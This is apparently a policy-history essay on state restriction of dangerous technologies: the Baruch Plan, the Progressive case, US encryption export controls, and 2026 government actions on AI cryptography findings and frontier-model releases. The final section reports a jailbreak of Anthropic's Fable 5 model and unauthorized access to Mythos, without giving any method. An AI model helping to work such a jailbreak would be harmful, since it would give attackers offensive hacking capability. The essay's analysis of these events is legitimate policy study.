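- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise cheating.
- Its staff would have free access to the countries concerned, and its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world.
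- Countries would face swift punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating material for one or seizing the Authority's property.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment for these offences.
- Control would arrive in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how only once the system was working.

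Baruch defended removing the veto because he thought there would be no time for long debates. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The main difficulty was the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and surrender its uranium while the United States still had its bombs. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, with the veto intact. That would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, adds that American troops were leaving Europe quickly and that Washington saw the bomb as its answer to the Soviet army.

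Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan in October as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Soviet diplomats also complained that the United States could always count on a majority of votes in the proposed Authority. Their position on inspection was weaker, since they seemed to oppose it altogether until one of their scientific advisers urged a more active approach. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection through the Security Council, but it offered the Americans little reassurance because he had a veto there.

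Baruch wanted a quick vote, but Time's *Atomic Age* reported that most of the twelve delegations resisted one and that he had to make his first concession. The commission accepted his plan in principle on 20 December by ten votes to none, with Poland abstaining. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reports that Gromyko withdrew from the discussion in protest. In the final vote on 30 December, ten countries again voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946) lists Gromyko's remaining objections: the plan put control outside the Security Council, it in effect rewrote the UN Charter's veto rules, and it did not ban atomic weapons as a first step. The plan could go no further without Soviet consent in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had failed.

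Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) notes that Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with what Stalin was doing at the time. Stalin probably did not want an agreement on any terms, and Baruch's terms gave him a respectable reason to refuse. The Americans hedged too, running their uranium plants at Oak Ridge at full capacity throughout the talks.

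### The Soviet bomb and the spies

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Its scientists had help from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team and passed details of the American design to Soviet intelligence. Compartmentalisation did little to stop him because he needed the information for his work.

The Soviet Union still needed its own scientists, even with the help of spies. A Wilson Center account describes the intelligence officers as little more than couriers. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, wrote many of the questions himself, and until August 1945 he was the only person in the project who could properly judge the answers. Fuchs's information probably saved Kurchatov's team a year or two by showing them a design that worked, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium.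 The secrets had spread easily, so the American monopoly lasted four years mainly because of this industrial work.

### The Progressive case and the limits of secrecy law

For three decades the government enforced the rules on restricted data against private citizens mostly by asking them to comply. In March 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium at the Commission's request. During these decades no court had to decide whether the government could censor a person who had never worked for it or seen its documents.

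In 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works, by his account from unclassified sources, and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. The government sued to stop publication. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a column written during the case, observed that on the government's theory, the information only had to meet the legal definition of restricted data, and the publisher had to have reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help another country. The government did not, on this theory, have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

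In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren agreed to block the article. He accepted that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of gifted scientists, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some mistakes. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would damage press freedom temporarily, whereas wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb twenty-six years after the first American explosion, which Warren took as a sign that the information was not easy to find. The same fact could equally show that the information was never the main obstacle.

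The injunction then drew attention to the secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* reports that the Department of Energy classified the letter and seven newspapers printed it anyway. According to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, officials also admitted that they had mistakenly declassified dozens of equally sensitive documents and put them on library shelves. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that explained the main principles, and the government dropped its case the next day.

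Morland's article came out in November. The case had taken six months and cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress*, so the law could still hurt a publisher who eventually won. The case also left the constitutional question open, because the appeal ended before a higher court could rule. The law had depended on people who knew the secret agreeing to keep it, and it failed within months once enough of them refused.

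### Who gained power

The restriction on private actors largely held, but the distribution of power still changed. No American company or citizen is known to have built a bomb or secretly produced material for one, even after Morland's article was published.

The president gained the most power. In August 1945, Truman had claimed the decision to use the bomb by ordering that nobody drop a third one without his express permission. The 1946 Act, which people often cite as the legal basis for this authority, does not mention use, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in The President and the Bomb begun by the historian Alex Wellerstein. The Act let the president decide how many weapons to make and whether the armed forces could hold them. His sole authority over use grew out of practice and his position as commander-in-chief, and neither Congress nor the defence secretary can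 veto his decision.

Truman feared that the military might use the bomb too soon, so he kept almost the entire stockpile in the Commission's custody, although the armed forces normally hold their own weapons. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military obtained custody of nearly every weapon, but it never regained the power to decide on its own to use one. That still required the president's authority, which he could give directly or delegate in advance.

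In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argues that the effects went much further. The Manhattan Project spent about two billion dollars without most of Congress knowing what it was for, and Wills treats it as the model for later secret programmes. He also argues that a president who might have to start a nuclear war within minutes came to look like a permanent wartime commander, with a claim to secrecy and obedience that the Constitution never gave him. *Secrecy, Science, and the National So-Called Security State*, from the anti-war campaign World BEYOND War, makes a similar case about secrecy alone, describing keeping dangerous knowledge secret as an essential function of modern government.

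Critics reply that Wills's argument puts too much weight on one weapon. Abraham Lincoln held people without trial during the Civil War, and Roosevelt interned Japanese Americans in 1942, so presidents did not need the bomb to stretch their powers. The rivalry with the Soviet Union would also have given Washington reason to build up intelligence agencies and a large peacetime army. Congress also secured some oversight through the 1946 Act, which created a joint committee of eighteen members, from both parties and both houses, and required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". This was more than Congress had during the war, but over 500 other members, and all the voters, still could not check what the eighteen had heard. Wills is most convincing about the launch decision, where the need for speed does exclude other people, and less so when he traces most of the modern presidency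 to the bomb.

Scientists helped to defeat the Army's bill and gained a formal advisory role, but their careers now depended on security clearances. In 1954 the Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, partly because of his past political associations. Companies did better than scientists, earning contracts first and reactor licences later without ever paying the full cost of developing the technology.

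The bomb created a new top rank among states. The 1946 Act ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American weapon, and Britain responded by testing its own in 1952. France and China followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then gave the status of nuclear-weapon state to the five countries that had already tested a bomb, and asked all others to renounce nuclear weapons. The United States had lost its monopoly, but it now shared an interest with the other four, including the Soviet Union, in preventing more countries from acquiring the bomb.

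### How well the comparison with AI works

People who write about AI governance often draw on this history, including those who now call for a Manhattan Project for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that do so. Many critics say the technologies are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz answers that much of its value does not depend on similarity. For instance, the Baruch Plan can serve as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead, and ambitious ideas are easier to discuss today because governments took the plan seriously. This defence is reasonable, but the review covers only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so it leans towards people who already found the comparison useful. A historical warning also applies only if the cause of the original failure is present again. Three differences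 between nuclear technology and AI matter most for state restriction.

Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that fissile material is scarce, whereas AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights. The United States kept control of plutonium within its borders but failed to control knowledge, with Fuchs and again with Hansen. Stolen weights are worse for a government than a stolen bomb design, because the thief gets a finished model, while a bomb still has to be built from the design.

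Someone who steals a model still needs compute to run it, so some of the researchers Hatz reviews treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium. The resemblance is only partial, because chips give off no radiation, which would make them harder for inspectors to detect, and running a stolen model takes far less hardware than training one. The 1946 Act could exempt small laboratories because a bomb needs a fairly predictable amount of material. A similar exemption for small AI projects would need constant revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Hatz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that the key ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind.

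The second difference is that the state created the atomic industry, whereas private firms created the AI industry. In 1946 Congress mostly moved government property from one agency to another, and the compensation clauses covered a few private patents and holdings. To do the same with AI, Congress would have to take some of the world's most valuable companies from their shareholders or bargain with those shareholders. The 1954 Act is a closer guide than the 1946 Act, since it let private firms own the plants and controlled them through licences, inspections and security clearances.

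The third difference is that AI has thousands of uses, while a bomb has one. Hatz finds this objection to the comparison throughout the literature, along with the point that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. The difference is smaller when AI is compared with atomic energy as a whole, which also had uses in medicine, research and power generation. Congress restricted those uses along with weapons in the 1946 Act and loosened the restrictions eight years later, when nuclear power still had almost no customers. AI already has more than a billion users, and many of them would object as soon as a similar law took effect.

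## Cryptography in the United States, 1976 to 2026

The US government tried for more than twenty years to restrict encryption, mainly to protect the NSA's work. Encryption is harder to restrict than atomic bombs, which require uranium and factories, because anyone with a computer and the right mathematics can encrypt a message.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier, which was practical for armies and embassies but not for strangers. In 1976 *New Directions in Cryptography*, by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, proposed *public-key cryptography*, in which each person has a public key that anybody can use to encrypt a message and a private key that decrypts it. The National Security Agency (NSA) had a near-monopoly on advanced code-making in the United States. Good encryption might now become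 available to everyone, including foreign governments whose codes the NSA could break.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT produced a working system called RSA the next year. The recipient picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a number e. The sender turns the message into a number m and sends c, the remainder when m^e is divided by n. The recipient also chooses a private number d so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), and gets m back by taking the remainder when c^d is divided by n.

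If p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 will work. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who can split n into its two primes can work out d. That is easy for 33, but in 1977 nobody knew how to do it in a reasonable time for a number hundreds of digits long.

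Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, discovered the ideas behind public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret. This withheld them from the public for only a few years, because academics who knew nothing of the British work rediscovered them.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The first warning to academics came from an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, who said he was writing as a private citizen. In July 1977 he told the professional body for electrical engineers that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners might break the arms export laws. Rivest and his colleagues stopped mailing copies of their paper for several months while MIT's lawyers looked into it. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two graduate students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought a tenured professor would be easier to defend.

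The government did have one clear legal power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office impose a *secrecy order* on a patent application. While the order lasts, the inventor gets no patent and can go to prison for up to two years for disclosing the invention. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device. A group of non-academic inventors in Seattle, led by Carl Nicolai, received one covering a voice scrambler.

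Davida's university protested, the press took up his case, and the government withdrew the order in June. It lifted the Seattle order in October. The law was poorly suited to academic research because it applied only to people who sought a patent, and an order could not recall a paper that colleagues had already read. In 1987 the government nevertheless issued an order, at the Army's request, against three Israeli mathematicians who had already described their work in public, but soon withdrew it.

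Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director from 1977, wanted Congress to give the agency power to review cryptography papers before publication. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary system instead. Authors would send their papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes, but they would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented even from the voluntary system.

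In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers had already advised the White House that using arms export rules to stop scientists from publishing on cryptography would violate the First Amendment. Voluntary review avoided the constitutional problem, but it worked only if everyone with a copy of a paper agreed to hold it back. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed, but a reviewer then gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

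### Encryption as a munition

Export law was more effective against companies. The State Department listed encryption products, including software, as munitions, so a firm needed a licence to sell them abroad, and the NSA advised on whether to grant it. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for ordinary software with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about a trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, spent eight days trying keys on spare computers before he found the 40-bit key protecting a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. Netscape offered Americans a 128-bit version, but many of them used the export version because it was easier to get.

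The export rules restricted domestic products without banning them, because most software companies did not want to build and maintain a separate version for export. Under the same rules, the State Department in 1994 allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had encryption programs printed in the back, but refused permission to export a floppy disk with the same programs on it.

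Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, came into conflict with the rules after he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. The program let anyone with a home computer use public-key encryption for free. He hurried to release it because the Senate was considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages. Other people put PGP on the internet, and it spread abroad within days.

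In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. The case had become famous by the time prosecutors dropped it in January 1996. They gave no reason, but they would have had to prove that Zimmermann was responsible for an export when someone else had posted the program, and a conviction would not have retrieved the copies already abroad. MIT Press had also published the full source code as a book, which anyone could carry out of the country and scan.

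### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach. It would offer the public strong encryption but make sure the government could get through it. The NSA had designed a device called the *Clipper chip* for secure telephones, which used a secret algorithm with an 80-bit key. *Key escrow* meant that the government held a spare copy of every chip's key. It worked like this:

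1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and its own permanent key, and split that key into two parts. The Treasury kept one part and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, kept the other.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chip encrypted this key with its permanent key and sent it along with the call, together with the serial number and a short checksum.
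3. Police with a wiretap order used a master key to read the serial number, obtained both parts of that chip's permanent key, and recovered the temporary key to hear the call.

Neither agency could listen alone, which was meant to reassure the public, but a 1994 *Time* and CNN poll found that about 80 per cent of Americans opposed the plan. Outsiders could not inspect the algorithm, and the stored spare keys would be an obvious target for thieves and spies. Also in 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the escrow system. A receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to verify the extra data, and such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values. A computer could try fake data until some passed, leaving the user with strong encryption that police could not open.

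A better checksum would have fixed the flaw Blaze found, so the flaw probably mattered less than the lack of customers. Foreign companies had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. Clipper was also voluntary, and the criminals it was supposed to catch could use PGP. The FBI became one of the few large buyers. The administration spent several more years promoting systems in which private firms would hold the spare keys, but most software companies objected, and few other governments were willing to require such systems.

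### Why the export rules gave way

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a short encryption program called Snuffle. It turned a *hash function*, which computes a fingerprint of a file, into a cipher. Hash functions could be exported without a licence but ciphers could not, and the State Department told him he needed one. He sued in 1995. His lawyers argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it was a *prior restraint*, meaning government censorship before publication. The government replied that it was regulating what code does when a computer runs it, not the ideas the code expresses.

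A federal judge agreed with Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals panel did too, by two votes to one. The panel was especially troubled that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no right to prompt review by a court. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's ruling, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case went back to the lower court and ended in 2003 without a binding national decision. As in the *Progressive* case over the hydrogen bomb, officials avoided a possible final defeat by giving up the restriction at issue. Other courts had split on the question, so the government might have won.

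Foreign competition gave officials a more practical reason to relent. MIT had published RSA before applying for a patent, so it could not patent the system in most other countries. Programmers there could use it for free, while Americans needed a licence. Two programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, a free encryption library that became the basis of software now running on much of the internet. A George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies argued that the export rules no longer kept encryption from foreigners and only stopped Americans from selling it to them. They exaggerated somewhat, because many foreign products were obscure and hard to use, and the rules did delay strong encryption in popular programs.

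The growth of online shopping and banking then brought in allies with much more money than civil liberties groups had. Customers had to send card numbers over a network that strangers could tap, and businesses wanted the same protection in every country where they operated. In 1996 a National Research Council committee that included former security officials concluded that wider use of encryption would, on balance, help the country. Most of its members had received classified briefings, and they reported that the public could debate the policy properly without the secret evidence. This weakened the government's usual answer to its critics.

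The government loosened its export rules in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less strict list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop ways for the government to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, so the new limit looked too low. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could sell retail products of any strength to nearly every country after a single government review. Programmers could publish source code online if they told the government where it was.

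Later that year NIST chose a new encryption standard for American government use after an open competition. Two Belgians had designed the winner.

### What the government kept

Under the 2000 rules, the government still reviewed products, banned exports to hostile countries and set tighter limits on some sales to foreign governments. The NSA could also get information without controlling who could use encryption, by stealing keys, breaking into computers to read data before it was encrypted, or collecting data from companies under surveillance law.

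In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that showed how much the agency relied on these methods. One programme had a budget of about $250 million a year to make commercial encryption products easier for the NSA to exploit, sometimes with the companies' help. Another copied traffic from the unencrypted links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centres abroad.

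The documents also renewed suspicion of a random-number generator that NIST had approved in 2006. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make its keys. The NSA had supplied the generator's constants, and two Microsoft researchers had warned in 2007 that whoever chose the constants could secretly know how to predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The United States had used a similar method much earlier. In 2020 *The Washington Post* reported, from a secret CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had owned the Swiss firm Crypto AG since 1970 and had sold rigged code machines to other governments.

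These methods are more selective and expensive than surveillance would be if nobody used strong encryption, and they can stop working once exposed. Google encrypted its internal links after the Snowden reports, and from 2014 Apple designed iPhones so that it could not unlock them for the police. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to help it unlock a dead gunman's phone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to break in.

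### The December 2026 request

The argument reopened in 2026 because AI models had become very good at mathematics. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. These talks had been going on privately since the summer.

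The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report, cites *The New York Times* as saying that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately reply to AFP's questions. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which small, tightly defined teams could continue if they coordinated closely with the agency. A full pause would slow discovery, while the narrower request would let it continue with the NSA among the first to know the results.

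On 30 November Anthropic published papers on *post-quantum cryptography*, methods meant to resist attack by both ordinary computers and the quantum computers that several countries are trying to build. The results were theoretical and posed no practical threat. Two days later the NSA warned that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in encryption already in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes an American official who said this was a different discovery from the published results. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" but called for a rapid upgrade of the country's systems.

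Upgrading to post-quantum encryption is urgent even if nobody can yet break current encryption. According to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that endorsed the US call to switch to NIST's post-quantum standards.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models,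 and they would not publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

The companies announced no pause. They defended their tests as a way to find weaknesses early enough for defenders to act, and AFP took this as a sign that the tests were continuing. The companies may still have accepted much of the narrower request, since restricting access to the findings is similar to confining the work to small teams. Outsiders cannot tell, because the request, the reply and the findings are secret.

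### Whether slowing the research would help

The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination between AI developers, security agencies and academic cryptographers. Goldwasser accepts that researchers may need to delay disclosing a weakness while others assess and fix it, but she argues that this is different from slowing the research. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, and thinks a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making them.

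Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses, and the AI companies that quote her want to continue developing AI. Her argument still has good historical support. GCHQ's secrecy did not stop others from rediscovering public-key cryptography, and foreign programmers supplied the encryption that American exporters could not.

However, the case for a pause is stronger than it was in the 1970s. Diffie and Hellman needed little more than paper, whereas these findings came from unreleased models that very few organisations can build. A rival might take months or years to repeat them, and intelligence officials told VandeHei they feared that China could steal the work instead. Each new result adds to what could be stolen. A short pause might therefore delay rivals, as the physicists' decision to withhold papers probably did in 1940.

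How much that time is worth depends on how quickly everyone else can change their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish changing their own in the first half of 2027, but WPXI reports that American and other officials have been aiming for 2031. A pause by two or three American companies is unlikely to hold back the rest of the world for that long, and it would not protect data that someone has already copied. Restricting the details of an attack while continuing to look for others seems the better policy, provided the developers can keep the details from being stolen.

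Some outside cryptographers want more openness than the companies offered. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi quotes a group of more than twenty who reviewed Anthropic's November papers. The group asked AI developers to share what they had tried, how much effort they had spent and which systems had resisted attack. Knowing which attacks failed helps people choose a replacement, and it helps a thief much less than knowing which attacks succeeded.

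The government would have trouble turning its request into an order. The Invention Secrecy Act would not apply to a finding that a company never tries to patent, and cryptography has no equivalent of the "born classified" rule for atomic weapons. But officials have informal influence. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, which gives a company a reason to cooperate on other matters.

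### Who gained and who lost power

Technology companies gained the most. They won the right to sell strong encryption worldwide, and they now decide how much protection billions of people get by default. Apple could make the FBI's work harder by changing a phone's design. Leung's thesis treats cryptography as a case of firms taking over innovation from the state. The 2026 findings extend that shift, because private companies were telling the NSA about weaknesses in encryption. The agency may already have known of some and had good reason not to say so, but Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics.

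Ordinary users gained protection from thieves and from routine government surveillance. They gained less protection from an agency that targets them individually, and encryption does not usually hide who they contact or when. They also depend on companies to upgrade their encryption, and are not told what is wrong with what they have.

Other states gained better codes for their own messages and industries that could compete with American ones. States that had bought rigged cipher machines had more to gain than most. The United States and rivals that spied on encrypted traffic lost some of their access, although the largest agencies could afford other methods.

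The NSA lost its near-monopoly on cryptographic knowledge and its power to decide how strong commercial encryption could be. It kept its budget, its skilled staff and its access to company data, and VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency able to test the most capable AI models thoroughly. Police forces lost more, because they had relied on tapping telephone calls with a warrant, and few can break into a locked device without help.

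## The United States limits the release of frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself which organisations could use its Mythos model. By July, according to press reports, the White House was deciding who got early access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress passed no law on this in between. Officials used requests, an executive order and export rules that nobody had previously used to control access to an AI model, and they have kept much of the resulting system secret.

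### Mythos and the White House's objection

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and offered it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Attackers can do little with a flaw once people have installed the fix, so a head start of a few months can help defenders a great deal.

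A small group from a private online forum got into Anthropic's Mythos without permission on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

Later that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. It was concerned about misuse, and also that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model, which the NSA was already using. The second concern was about keeping the government's priority access, not about public safety.

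The White House's objection had no legal force but seems to have delayed the expansion by about a month. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, twice the number the White House had opposed. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

### Executive Order 14409

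President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. Its section on frontier models, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up this arrangement:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can hack.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
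3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold.

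Developers do not have to take part. The order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But two routine clauses at the end of the order weaken this assurance. One preserves any power that an agency already has under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The other states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue officials who kept a model for sixty days instead of thirty, or who let the developer's trade secrets leak.

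### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

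The ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign. A user's internet connection shows roughly where they are, but the ban applied to a Canadian in Chicago as well as one in Toronto. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous Fable 5 was, but both accept that someone had found a *jailbreak*, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. A company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem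 or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The government's letter gave no details, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak turned up a few minor, known flaws, and found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak.

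Anthropic also distinguished a *narrow* jailbreak, which works in particular circumstances, from a *universal* one, which removes most of a model's safeguards. Testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that withdrew models because of them would block nearly all new models.

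Neither side has published its evidence in full, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute, so its warning went against its financial interest and deserves some weight. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the problem. The administration was also in a separate fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the directive. The government's choice of target therefore looks at least partly political, though the danger may have been real.

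On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the consumer product, which stayed unavailable even though it was less capable at hacking. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

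### Whether export law covers a model on a server

The Commerce Department used an *is-informed letter*, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, whereas a new regulation normally requires public notice and a comment period. Commerce had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

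Both grounds have weak points. The regulation is about particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. It was also unclear what Commerce was controlling. Export law covers "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use some other controlled item, and the letter did not identify that item.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things that Commerce might have meant to control:

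- **The weights.** These fit the law best, and a Biden administration rule of January 2025 had covered them, although the Trump administration never enforced it. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use a model. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the people best able to fix the jailbreak.
- **Dangerous answers.** Working instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled technology. In that case a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's safeguards cannot block such answers reliably, which is the point the two sides dispute.
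- **Any use of the model.** This is how Anthropic understood the directive, and it has the weakest legal basis.

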